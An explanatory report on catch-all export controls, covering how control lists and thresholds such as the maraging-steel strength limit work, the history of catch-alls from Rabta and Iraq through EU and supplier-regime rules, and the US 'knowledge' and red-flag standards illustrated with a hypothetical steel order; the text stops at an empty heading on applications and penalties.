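# Catch-all export controls on end use and end users, and their use for AI

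## What control lists do, what they miss, and what a catch-all adds

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission, called an export licence, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most of these controls use control lists, which are published lists of the items that need a licence. Most entries specify an item by a measurable property such as strength, range or processing speed. A catch-all control requires a licence for something that otherwise needs none, because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will use it for. Governments first wrote catch-all controls to keep ordinary industrial goods out of programmes to build weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and usually the missiles that deliver them. Since 2022 the United States has extended catch-all controls to parts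 of the AI industry.

### How a control list works

Dual-use items are harder to control than tanks and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines them as goods, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades can also cut missile parts, but governments want most of the trade in machine tools to go ahead. So when an item is on a control list, an official reviews the item, the buyer and the stated purpose before it ships, and usually approves the export.

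Control lists describe products by their technical characteristics rather than by name. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) gives the example of infrared cameras, which the European Union's dual-use list describes as cameras with a particular kind of heat sensor that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. The company, then the licensing officer, and finally customs must each decide whether a camera matches that description. Numerical criteria make this much easier, because they can all measure the same thing and get the same answer.

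Governments mostly do not write these lists alone, since a buyer who meets a control in one country can simply order from the country next door. Four informal groups of exporting states, the supplier regimes, agree on common lists:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment, and the dual-use goods that could help to make nuclear weapons.
- The Australia Group covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
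- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles that can deliver WMD, and the technology behind them.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms, and dual-use goods with military uses outside the WMD field.

None of the four regimes can bind a company. Each member government copies the agreed entries into its own law, and the general understanding is that it may add items but not drop them. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses a code letter under an entry to show which regime it came from, such as N for the nuclear dual-use list or W for Wassenaar.

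### One number: the strength of maraging steel

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor, so that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Faster rotors separate the atoms better, but they need stronger walls to keep from bursting. Maraging steel, a high-nickel alloy with very little carbon, is strong enough to make good rotors. It also has ordinary uses, and *Maraging steels*, by the steelmaker Aubert & Duval, lists fasteners, welded assemblies and aircraft landing hooks among them.

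The dual-use list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers maraging steel "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C. Tensile strength is the pull a material can take, per unit of area, before it breaks. The entry applies to steel that can reach that strength before or after heat treatment. Maraging steel gains much of its strength in a final round of heating, so without those words an exporter could ship it soft and let the buyer harden it. A note exempts pieces that measure 75 millimetres or less in every direction. The threshold looks stable. The group issued a consolidated list in April 2026, and the only change from its 2025 meeting that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reports concerns turboexpanders, a kind of cooling machinery.

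What happens at 1,949 MPa? Legally, the entry stops applying. Physically, almost nothing changes. In a thin spinning tube the stress in the wall equals the density of the material times the square of the wall's speed, so the highest speed that the wall can survive is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\sigma / \rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength and $\rho$ the density. Because of the square root, a steel that falls 5% short of the threshold gives up only about 2.5% of the speed. A programme that cannot get the listed steel could accept slightly slower machines and build more of them.

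The list's treatment of aluminium suggests that steel just under the 1,950 MPa threshold would still be useful for rotors. The list also covers aluminium alloy tubes for rotors if they are more than 75 millimetres across and have a strength of at least 460 MPa. Aluminium is roughly a third as dense as steel, so a spinning aluminium rotor puts less stress on its own wall. Even so, the same formula gives a rotor at 460 MPa only about four-fifths of the speed that steel at 1,950 MPa allows. If the suppliers think tubes for a rotor that slow should need a licence, they can hardly regard steel a few per cent under the threshold as harmless.

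The threshold is no lower than 1,950 MPa partly because of the steel trade. An aerospace standard of September 2025 for plate of one common maraging steel allows any strength from 1,750 to 2,000 MPa, according to a summary by Intertek Inform (2025), a seller of technical standards. The threshold therefore falls within the range of a single commercial grade, and a lower one would bring all of that aerospace plate into the licensing system. The group's members say they word the dual-use list narrowly, to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains this account of their rules, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, circulates for them. The threshold is thus a compromise between security and trade, and a government that weighs the two differently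 can set a lower one. One schedule of UK regulations, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, starts at 1,200 MPa for steel sheet and plate, and lists maraging steel separately, outside the usual dual-use entries.

### Where lists fail

The simplest way around a control list is to buy goods just below its threshold, as the steel example shows. This works wherever a buyer can accept slightly worse goods or use more of them.

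Other goods are left off control lists because they are too ordinary. A weapons programme needs pumps, valves, wiring and computers like any other industrial project, and no technical parameter distinguishes its pumps from those used in a dairy. The nuclear suppliers sometimes remove items from their list for this reason. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes how their technical experts discuss dropping controls on items so widely available that control is no longer feasible. The list also has standing exemptions for software that shops sell from stock without restriction and for technology in the public domain. These choices are sensible because a licence requirement on such goods would overwhelm the licensing office and do little to stop a buyer who can get the same thing elsewhere.

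Control lists don't cover goods that are not on them, and at least one government has exploited this gap. According to the suppliers' own account in the IAEA circular, evidence emerged in the early 1990s that a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with a secret weapons programme had bought dual-use goods that the suppliers' rules did not then cover, and had used them to build equipment that the rules did cover. The suppliers responded in 1992 by adding a list of dual-use goods to their controls.

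That response has a limit, because a list that grows to include everything a military might use no longer usefully separates some goods from others. Evans gives a good historical example. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted goods into those that navies could seize in any war, those they could seize under certain conditions, and those they could not seize. Each state could move goods to a stricter category on its own authority, and over the course of the First World War, essentially all trade became contraband.

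Control lists also miss technology that is newer than they are. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and decides by consensus, normally once a year. The last complete overhaul of its lists began in 2010, took three years and produced 54 amendments, according to a text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). One amendment raised the maximum diameter of controlled centrifuges from 400 to 650 millimetres. A separate entry covers tubes made with carbon fibre or aramids (strong synthetic fibres such as Kevlar), which can serve as rotors for those centrifuges. The group did not update this entry to match until about a decade later, as its note on the amendment explains, and the 650-millimetre figure appears in the July 2023 edition. The gap arose because the two entries were in separate documents and one was updated without the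 other, not because anyone had argued that wider tubes were safe.

National law adds a further delay after the regimes agree on a change. The EU's November 2025 update brought in a missile list dated March 2024 and a Wassenaar list dated December 2024, lags of 20 and 11 months, according to the European Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the same update also added items that the EU's member states wanted to control even though the regimes had failed to reach unanimity on them. An EU-only entry of this kind gets around the veto but lacks the shared controls that the regimes exist to provide.

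Broader wording would help with some of this, since an entry for "high-strength steel" has no threshold to stay just below and does not go out of date. But Evans describes the choice as one between two bureaucracies, one that keeps updating precise lists and one that interprets broad lists and handles many more applications. Another drawback of precision is that a sufficiently exact description of a sensitive item, on a public list, starts to resemble a blueprint for it.

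### What a catch-all adds

A catch-all control requires a licence for specific end uses or end users when the item's classification and destination would not otherwise require one. This definition comes from *EAR Part 744*, a set of training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's dual-use controls. An end use is what an exported item will finally be used for, and an end user is whoever will finally use it. Under such a rule, an exporter can sell 1,900 MPa steel to a maker of landing gear without a licence, but needs one for the same steel if it knows that the steel will become a centrifuge rotor for a weapons programme.

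Three things can trigger the requirement.

- **The use.** The US nuclear catch-all applies to every item subject to the country's export regulations, down to the most ordinary, if it is for nuclear explosives, for nuclear work outside international inspection, or for certain sensitive activities such as isotope separation (the process a centrifuge performs) even under inspection.
- **The user.** Some buyers are a concern whatever they order. The United States requires a licence for any item subject to its regulations that is going to the military-intelligence organisations of certain countries, China and Russia among them. The exporter does not have to work out what such a body wants with a pump.
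- **A government notice.** Officials may know something about a buyer that the seller does not. They can write to a company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence, or publish a list of named buyers for everyone to check.

For the first two, the duty usually arises from the exporter's own knowledge, and the law defines in some detail what counts as knowledge. A notice takes the place of that knowledge.

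How far a catch-all reaches depends on how it describes the forbidden use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines call on governments to require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. For listed items, the guidelines also cover use in nuclear fuel plants outside international inspection. Unlisted steel for an uninspected enrichment plant therefore falls under the group's catch-all only if someone connects the plant to a bomb. The American catch-all names isotope separation itself, so it does not require that connection. The main attraction of catch-all controls is that a buyer cannot avoid either rule by ordering steel too weak to be listed.

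Evans observes that any export control system assumes that a state can define the items it worries about, identify whom to keep them from, and control their movement. A catch-all relaxes the first assumption but depends much more on the second. This trade-off underlies most of the history of these rules. With a list, an honest exporter can test a sample of steel to see whether it is controlled, and a customs officer can check the answer. But the buyer can read the same threshold and design around it. Redesign doesn't avoid a catch-all, because the purpose of the purchase stays the same, but the buyer can lie about that purpose or buy through a trading company. The rule then works only if somebody, whether the seller, a bank or an intelligence agency, finds out in time.

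Rules for AI have also started with numerical thresholds, such as a chip's processing power or the amount of computation used to train a model. Where those thresholds fail, could governments rely on catch-alls tied to dangerous training or military use? And who would have to know what a customer was doing with the chips, the model or the rented computers for such a rule to apply?

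## How catch-alls arose and spread, 1989 to 2004

During the 1970s American officials noticed that weapons programmes could still buy common goods without a licence, even though the United States had one of the broadest export control systems in the world. In the early 1980s they closed part of this gap by requiring a licence for any item meant for nuclear weapons, reactors or fuel, as Nilsson (2000) recounted in *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech for the US Commerce Department. No such rule covered chemical weapons or missiles until after two scandals, one over a factory in Libya and the other over Iraq's purchases from Western industry before the Gulf War of 1991.

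### Rabta and the German reforms

On 1 January 1989 the *New York Times* reported that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. Libya called the site a pharmaceutical factory. Imhausen claimed to be building a drug plant in Hong Kong, and the plans that the state-owned engineering firm Salzgitter drew for that plant ended up in Libya. The West German government at first denied having evidence, then had to admit that its intelligence service had passed on earlier warnings. In 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Imhausen's managing director to five years in prison. When Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent.

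West Germany had already put certain chemical plants on its export control list in 1984, after German equipment turned up in Iraq's poison-gas production. But a mustard gas plant contains many of the same vessels, pipes and pumps as a drug or pesticide plant, and an official has little reason to stop them if the papers list Hong Kong as the destination. Rabta was therefore partly a failure of the list and partly fraud. A catch-all helps with the first problem. It would also have made Imhausen's managers liable for every valve they knowingly sent to Rabta, but it would not have revealed to officials that the Hong Kong plant did not exist.

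The German government told parliament that it regretted that German exports had gone into WMD and missiles, and condemned the part some companies and individuals had played. It described a reform of the entire control system, with much stricter law and a larger administration to apply it. A law of November 1990 made it a crime for Germans to help develop or produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even from abroad. Exporters of sensitive goods had to name a senior manager who was personally responsible for compliance, and in 1992 the government opened a separate Federal Export Office to handle licences.

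Germany also adopted a broad catch-all, which required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew of a forbidden use or the government told the exporter of one. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1994) noted in *Reducing the Burdens on Industry* that the German rule applied to all dual-use exports, not only those meant for WMD. The only other countries the office knew of with a knowledge test for every kind of commodity were the United States and Japan.

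Even after these changes, the German system depended on exporters telling the truth. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* concedes that a dishonest exporter could still deceive the authorities with a respectable-looking front company, though this had become harder and riskier.

### Iraq's purchases before 1991

Iraq is the treaty member that the nuclear suppliers describe as having secretly assembled controlled equipment from uncontrolled parts. Iraq's other weapons programmes had bought goods in much the same way. According to Nilsson, American officials discovered before and during the Gulf War that Iraq had used "low-level dual-use items" to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Governments had either left these items off their control lists or controlled them only lightly.

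A British case shows how export controls can fail when officials have only a list to consult. In April 1990 customs officers at Teesport seized enormous steel tubes that the paperwork described as piping for a petrochemical plant. They were sections of the barrel of a "supergun" for Iraq. The manufacturers had asked the British trade ministry about the order two years earlier, and officials had told them that it needed no licence because they had checked the tubes against a list and found no matching entry for industrial piping.

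After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had also been enriching uranium with calutrons. These machines use large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, and few export officials in the 1980s were watching for their parts. The American rules described below date from the winter of 1990–91, before the discovery, but it soon became a standard argument for them.

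### The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush declared a national emergency over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. On 13 December the administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which led to three regulations in March 1991. Bush (1991), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, described them:

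- The first raised the number of chemical weapons precursors (ingredients for making the agents) under general control from 11 to 50. Exporters now needed a licence to send any of the 50 anywhere outside NATO and the Australia Group. Until then, the other 39 had needed one only for eight countries, including Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.
- The second required a licence for certain dual-use equipment related to chemical and biological weapons if it was going to any of 28 destinations.
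- The third required a licence for any export at all if the exporter "knows or is informed" by the government that it will serve a chemical, biological or missile programme, at any stage from designing the weapon to using it.

Only the third rule was a catch-all. The other two extended ordinary list controls to more chemicals, equipment and countries, and took effect at once. The administration published the third as a proposal for public comment, and it came into force later in 1991.

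The third rule also went beyond goods. American citizens and companies needed a licence to knowingly assist a chemical, biological or missile weapons project, or to take part in designing, building or exporting a whole chemical plant that would make weapons precursors, which is close to what Imhausen did at Rabta. As Nilsson explained, these limits on people applied whatever the origin of the items involved. An American engineer could therefore break the rule without shipping anything from the United States.

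The end of the Cold War, as well as Iraq, helps explain the timing. Western governments were cutting the control lists they had used against the Soviet bloc, and US licence applications fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999, by Nilsson's figures. By then more than 95% of US exports were not on the Commerce Department's control list. Nilsson described EPCI as the tool for balancing this freer trade against the danger of WMD. Catch-alls made it less risky to take a product off the list, because the government could still stop a particular sale.

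### What exporters objected to

American exporters disliked the third rule, and the Office of Technology Assessment recorded their complaints in detail. Their broadest complaint was that almost every exporter would need a costly programme to investigate its customers, in effect doing intelligence work for the government. They also doubted that the rule would achieve much, since a weapons programme could buy the same pump from a country without such a rule. This grievance was familiar, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that earlier foreign policy controls imposed by the United States alone had seriously damaged its reputation as a reliable supplier and hurt companies whose foreign competitors faced no such limits.

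Other complaints concerned fairness among American companies. Criminal firms would not apply for a licence, and many honest firms didn't apply because they had never heard of the rule, which left conscientious firms at a disadvantage. The government's notices could make this worse, because a company warned about a bad customer lost the sale, while a competitor that had received no warning was free to take it. Commerce Department officials acknowledged that they had sometimes warned firms selectively and promised to improve.

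The department tried to answer the first complaint with guidance in December 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment described the earlier rule as covering almost any item that the exporter knew might be used "in any way" in a weapons programme. The guidance limited it to items that the programme would employ directly. It also told companies to look for "red flags", unusual circumstances that point to an improper use or destination. Companies had no duty to check what a customer had told them unless they found a red flag, in which case they had to make inquiries. If the answers did not resolve the suspicion, they had to hold the sale and tell the government. A company could not protect itself by instructing staff to avoid bad news about customers. Nilsson later gave the example of a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer, a red flag that needs little expertise to spot.

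Defenders of the rule answered the point about foreign competitors by arguing that nobody should sell a gun to a criminal just because another shop might, which is sound in principle. They also argued that the rule produces information. If a military research institute orders parts suitable for calutrons, the supplier may guess their purpose, but without a legal duty it has little reason to tell anyone. Finally, they noted that no company appeared to have been penalized for failing to apply when it should have known to. The lack of penalties should have reassured honest exporters, but it could equally mean that nobody was enforcing the rule.

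The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted to replace the "knows or is informed" test with a single published list of every controlled product, country and end user. Its draft law would have allowed permanent entries only where the other main supplier countries agreed to equivalent controls. The list would have given exporters certainty. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that publishing a suspect's name can reveal how intelligence agencies found it, and that an exposed front company can reopen under another name. Some suspicions also turn out to be wrong. The office discussed a compromise in which companies would have to apply for a license only when the government told them to. The government could still have stopped a sale, but it would have lost the reports from companies.

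By 2000 the Commerce Department was printing the names of some buyers of concern in the government's official gazette, after which every exporter counted as informed. Nilsson said that officials had developed the "informed" process at the request of industry, because exporters did not know which buyers worried the government. That account is incomplete, since the proposal of March 1991 already included the words "is informed". The legal power probably came first, and a regular procedure for using it came later. Nilsson also described "knows" as covering an exporter with reason to believe that its goods would go into WMD. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment had reported that broader standard only for nuclear exports.

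### Europe's version

The White House (1991) conceded from the start that "the United States cannot do the job alone." American diplomats pressed their allies for comparable measures at Australia Group meetings in December 1990 and May 1991, and at a meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime in March 1991. At first the allies agreed only to longer control lists. Bush reported an agreement to control all 50 precursors and, in principle, dual-use equipment for chemical weapons, but the United States was still asking its allies to adopt end-user controls.

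The European Union adopted a catch-all well before the supplier regimes did, because goods move freely within its single market. If Germany stopped a sale to a suspicious buyer, the goods could travel to a member state with laxer rules and leave the EU from there. The first common dual-use rules came in December 1994, in a regulation (No 3381/94) and a separate decision that contained the lists.

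Germany wanted its partners to accept something like its own law, but the Office of Technology Assessment reported during the negotiations that Germany seemed willing to settle for a rule that applied only when the government informed the exporter, and only for WMD and missiles. The final text of Article 4 required a licence for unlisted goods if the government told the exporter that they "are or may be intended" for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles to deliver them. It went slightly further by also requiring an exporter that was itself aware of such a use to notify the government, which then decided whether to require a licence.

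An American exporter that knows of a forbidden use automatically needs a licence, so the sale is unlawful until an official approves it. Under the European rule, the exporter only has to report what it knows, and it needs a licence once the authorities decide to require one. The European exporter carries less of the legal risk, and how well the control works depends more on how quickly a government office handles these reports.

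A second regulation, No 1334/2000, replaced the first in 2000. It covered software and technology sent electronically, which the 1994 text had not, and it added two military triggers. One applied to unlisted items for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The other applied to parts for illegally exported military goods. Member states could also go beyond the common rule and require a licence if the exporter had grounds to suspect a WMD use but was not aware of one.

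*Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016) describes export control as "political, multilateral, and event-driven". The European rules fit this description fairly well, although the multilateral rules came almost six years after Rabta, the event that drove them.

### The supplier regimes follow

The supplier regimes took longer still to adopt catch-alls. The National Academies described the Australia Group of 1991 as having no formal basis, no required conduct for its members and no collective penalty when a buyer broke a promise about end use. The group adopted formal guidelines, including a catch-all clause, in June 2002, after the attacks of September 2001 had made terrorists' access to chemical and biological weapons an urgent concern. The Missile Technology Control Regime adopted a catch-all in September 2003. The Wassenaar Arrangement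 agreed on a more limited statement that December. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its catch-all in May 2004, a few months after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

| Text | Trigger | Who must act | Weapons covered | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 3381/94, Article 4 | Government notice, or the exporter's awareness | If told, the exporter applies for a licence; if aware, it notifies and the government decides | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles to deliver them | Binding law |
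| Australia Group, 2002 | As in the EU | As in the EU | Chemical and biological weapons | Members state that they "will" do this |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 2003 | As in the EU | As in the EU, but the duty to notify applies only as far as national controls allow | Delivery systems for WMD, except manned aircraft | Members state that they "will" do this |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 2003 | As in the EU, but only for destinations under an arms embargo | As in the EU | Conventional military uses, as each state defines them | Members will take "appropriate measures" |
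| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | The items "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity | Left to national law | Nuclear explosives | Members "should" do this |

Three of the four regimes used wording very close to the EU's, so the European compromise, rather than the stricter American rule, became the international standard for what an exporter must do with its own knowledge. The nuclear suppliers left the point open. Under their clause, a government could comply either by relying entirely on its own notices or by requiring companies to act on what they know.

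The difference between "will" and "should" in the last column is small, because even a regime member that "will" do something has made only a political promise, which no court can enforce. The stronger word mainly exposes a member that has done nothing to more embarrassment at meetings. Most of the texts are weaker still on sharing information about refusals. Both the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourage members to tell one another when they refuse an export under a catch-all.

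### Why Wassenaar's statement is narrower

Wassenaar's 2003 statement on non-listed dual-use items takes its mechanism from the EU's second regulation. A member will require a licence when it informs an exporter that unlisted items are or may be for a military end use, and an exporter that is aware of such a use must notify its government. Both rules apply only if the destination is under a binding UN Security Council arms embargo, or a regional one that the exporting state is bound by or has chosen to follow. Where only a regional embargo exists, some members may therefore have to act on a sale that others can ignore.

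The statement also leaves each state to define "military end use". Under the guide in a footnote, the term means use together with an item on the state's own list of military goods. That would cover a component for a tank, but probably not office computers for a defence ministry.

The other regimes could agree on more because they deal with weapons that most governments think almost nobody should acquire. Wassenaar deals with conventional arms, and nearly every country has an army that it may lawfully equip. Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), avoided this problem because its members shared an adversary. They decided together which destinations to restrict, as the National Academies describe, and jointly reviewed exports of the most sensitive goods. In 1994, as CoCom was closing, the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that without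 opposing blocs, members of its successor would agree less about whom to target. An arms embargo is one of the few cases where they already agree on a target, so members could attach a catch-all to it without naming anyone new. Individual states can restrict more under national law, and the United States later did so for military uses in China.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, whether or not it belongs to a supplier regime. The resolution deals mainly with non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and private smugglers, but paragraph 3 requires all states to have "appropriate effective" controls over exports and goods passing through their territory. These controls must cover related funds and services, and states must establish "end-user controls" and penalties for violations.

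This duty probably does not amount to a catch-all. It applies to "related materials", which a footnote defines as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, and that could be used to make, use or deliver WMD. A state could meet the requirement by licensing listed goods and checking who will receive them. These checks help officials decide on an application, but they do not create the need for one, as a catch-all does. Nothing in the paragraph clearly demands a catch-all.

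The argument that relevant arrangements "cover" unlisted goods seems strained, even if those arrangements include the supplier regimes, whose guidelines now ask members to control such goods. It would make the obligations of every UN member depend on clauses written by a few dozen exporting states, one of which, the nuclear suppliers' clause, did not yet exist when the Council voted. Paragraph 6 of the resolution is also evidence against this reading, since it calls on states to develop national control lists and does not mention goods outside them. The committee that monitors the resolution does record whether a state has a catch-all, which puts mild pressure on those without one.

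### Denial notices and unlisted goods

Exporting states have another way to stop a buyer who is refused in one country from buying in another. When a regime member refuses a licence, it sends the others a denial notice with details of the goods and the buyer. Under a "no undercut" promise, a member that receives an application for essentially the same sale consults the government that refused it before approving it. The Missile Technology Control Regime was working on this basis by 1991, according to the National Academies. Wassenaar's version is much weaker. Members may still approve a sale that another member has denied, but if they approve an essentially identical sale within three years of the denial, they must tell the rest, normally within 30 to 60 days.

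The promise is easy to apply to listed goods, because the second seller also has to ask for a licence, but a seller of unlisted goods may not have to. Suppose Germany learns that an order for 1,900 MPa maraging steel is really for centrifuge rotors and blocks the sale. The buyer then turns to a mill in another country. The steel is below the control list's threshold, so this mill needs a licence only if it knows about the rotors or its own government warns it. Otherwise it ships the steel, and its government has not broken the promise, because it never had an application to refuse.

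A denial notice for unlisted goods works only if the second government warns its own companies, but it may not know which of them the buyer will approach next. It can write to the most likely ones, which leaves the rest free to make the sale, or publish the buyer's name, which risks exposing the intelligence behind the German refusal. American exporters had complained of the same problem among themselves in the early 1990s. It is worse between countries because the government with the information cannot instruct the company that needs it.

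Many catch-all cases also never produce a denial notice, because a company warned about a customer will often drop the deal without applying for a licence. There is then no formal refusal to circulate, and the buyer can try elsewhere with no refusal on record. Even when a refusal exists, it can be hard to say what an "essentially identical" sale would be. Unlike a listed item, an order for industrial pumps has no entry number or measurable parameters, and a buyer can change the model or split the order between two trading companies.

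The EU's 2000 regulation partly addressed this. A member state that imposed a licence requirement on an unlisted item had to inform the other member states where appropriate. They had to give the information due consideration and pass it to their customs offices as far as possible. The duty to inform began when a government imposed the requirement, so it covered cases where the company dropped the sale before any refusal. Each government still decided whether to warn its own exporters.

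## How a catch-all works in national law: knowing, being told and applying

In a hypothetical case, a steel distributor in Ohio with 30 employees receives an email from a trading company in Dubai that wants 8 tonnes of maraging steel, in solid round bars, for about $400,000. After its final heat treatment, the steel reaches a strength of 1,900 MPa, just short of the nuclear suppliers' threshold. The trading company gives the end use as "industrial tooling" and does not name its customer. Toolmakers use maraging steel for dies and moulds, so this may well be true. Does the distributor need a licence?

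### Classifying the steel and screening the buyer

The distributor starts with the control list. The nuclear entry does not apply, because this steel cannot reach 1,950 MPa even when fully hardened. The missile suppliers' entry for maraging steel has a much lower strength threshold, but it covers only sheet, plate and tube, and these are solid bars. The steel therefore counts as EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but match no entry on the list. Most EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a licence.

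The distributor then checks everyone involved in the sale against the government's published lists. In its guidance on diversion risk, BIS (2024) names four: the Entity List, the Unverified List, the Military End-User List and the Denied Persons List. To add a party to the Entity List, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it is, or may become, involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. Tongele and colleagues explain that the list can also name an address, which helps when one office houses a series of short-lived companies. The Unverified List covers buyers that American officials tried but failed to verify, for example because they could not find the company or it could not show where earlier shipments had gone. An exporter may still sell to a buyer on this list, but must first get a statement from the buyer about the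 end use, end user and destination.

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended some Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates, but that November it suspended the change for a year. *List Controls vs Catch-All Controls in Japan* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese compliance software company, reports that the United States and China have since announced that the suspension will last until January 2027.

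The Dubai company is on none of the lists. This says little about a company that opened last year.

### Warning signs and the duty to ask

The nuclear catch-all is section 744.2 of the EAR, titled *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. It forbids exporting an item without a licence if the exporter knows the item will be used "directly or indirectly" in one of the nuclear activities described earlier. It exempts exports to 22 countries, nearly all of them American allies, but not to the United Arab Emirates. The distributor therefore needs a licence if it knows the bars will become centrifuge parts. Parallel sections cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

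The red flag guidance of 1993, which lets an exporter rely on the customer's word unless something looks suspicious, now appears in a longer form as a supplement to the EAR. BIS gives 29 examples of red flags, although it has suspended the one about ownership. Most of the recent additions concern chips and supercomputers, but several of the older ones fit this order. The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use, the shipping instructions give a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination, and the buyer wants to pay the whole price in cash although the distributor offered the usual 60 days' credit.

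Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Trading companies, for example, often hide their customers' names so that suppliers can't sell to those customers directly. But once the distributor has seen the red flags, it is supposed to ask who will use the steel, where and for what. It could ask for a statement signed by the final customer, and check whether that customer makes dies and has a furnace to harden them. Unless the answers explain the red flags, the distributor should drop the sale or send BIS the facts, normally as a licence application, and wait for a reply.

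Suppose the trading company replies only that its customer is "a reputable die maker". The distributor is no longer free to rely on the buyer's word, but it does not obviously *know* anything either.

### What counts as knowledge

BIS's current *Definitions of Terms* sets out what it means to "know" something under the EAR. Knowledge includes positive knowledge that something is the case or is substantially certain to happen. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that it is the case or will happen. The government can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

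If the buyer writes that the bars are for centrifuges, the distributor has positive knowledge. If the buyer attaches a drawing of a rotor end cap, a distributor that recognises the part is aware of a high probability that the bars are for centrifuges. A distributor that recognises the part, files the drawing away and ships the steel has consciously disregarded a fact. A distributor that guesses what the attachment shows and tells its staff not to open it has wilfully avoided a fact. Covering the last two cases stops an exporter from escaping liability by denying that it reached a conclusion.

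American anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988, and the EAR has used it since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. In both fields, a company may prefer not to learn certain facts, such as where the money goes when it pays an agent an enormous commission. BIS relied on the phrase again in May 2025, in a warning about AI training that the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) summarised for chip companies and data centres.

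The definition of "knowledge" gives no number for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not". BIS maintained that this would change nothing in practice, because companies already treated the two as equivalent. If so, the threshold is near 50%, though the ordinary meaning of "high probability" suggests something higher. On either reading, a distributor that has asked its questions and honestly estimates a 20% chance that its goods are for a centrifuge does not have knowledge. That result is uncomfortable, since a one-in-five chance of supplying a nuclear weapons programme is very bad. Asking questions after a red flag helps mainly because the answers tend to move the estimate up or down.

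The test applies at the time of export. An exporter that is aware of a high probability of a forbidden use needs a licence, even if the steel later ends up in a forging die. If a buyer deceives an honest exporter and the steel goes into a centrifuge, the exporter has not broken the rule.

BIS states that its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so a failure to ask about red flags is probably not a violation by itself, but it can be used as evidence of one. An exporter that saw three red flags, asked nothing and shipped the goods gives the government a good argument for wilful avoidance. If BIS shows that the exporter also had a policy of avoiding bad news, it will usually treat the policy as a reason for a heavier penalty.

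The definition is also more lenient than some of its wording suggests. It treats "reason to know" as a synonym for "know", whereas in other areas of law the phrase often covers what a sensible person would have worked out. The 2004 proposal would have moved the EAR in that direction by treating an exporter as having knowledge if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the forbidden use was more likely than not. In return, BIS proposed a safe harbour from penalties for exporters that screened the parties, resolved the red flags and reported these steps to BIS before shipping. The safe harbour would not have protected anyone who actually knew of the forbidden use. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

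BIS did not adopt the new definition, and its 2024 guidance still quotes the old one. The proposal had some appeal for cautious companies because it would have given them an official answer to rely on, but a distributor could have lost a sale to a faster competitor during the 45-day wait.

A company's knowledge is harder to establish, because several people may each know part of the facts. Suppose a salesman for the Ohio distributor heard at a trade fair that the Dubai company buys for an enrichment plant, and never told the clerk who prepares the export papers. Under the BIS guidance, the government can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. The Export Law Blog, discussing a case against the manufacturer Amplifier Research, objected that the definition does not address when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. BIS says companies should have procedures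 for passing such information to senior staff, and that lacking them could itself count as self-blinding. In a firm of 30 people, the procedure may simply be to tell the owner.

### The application and the penalties

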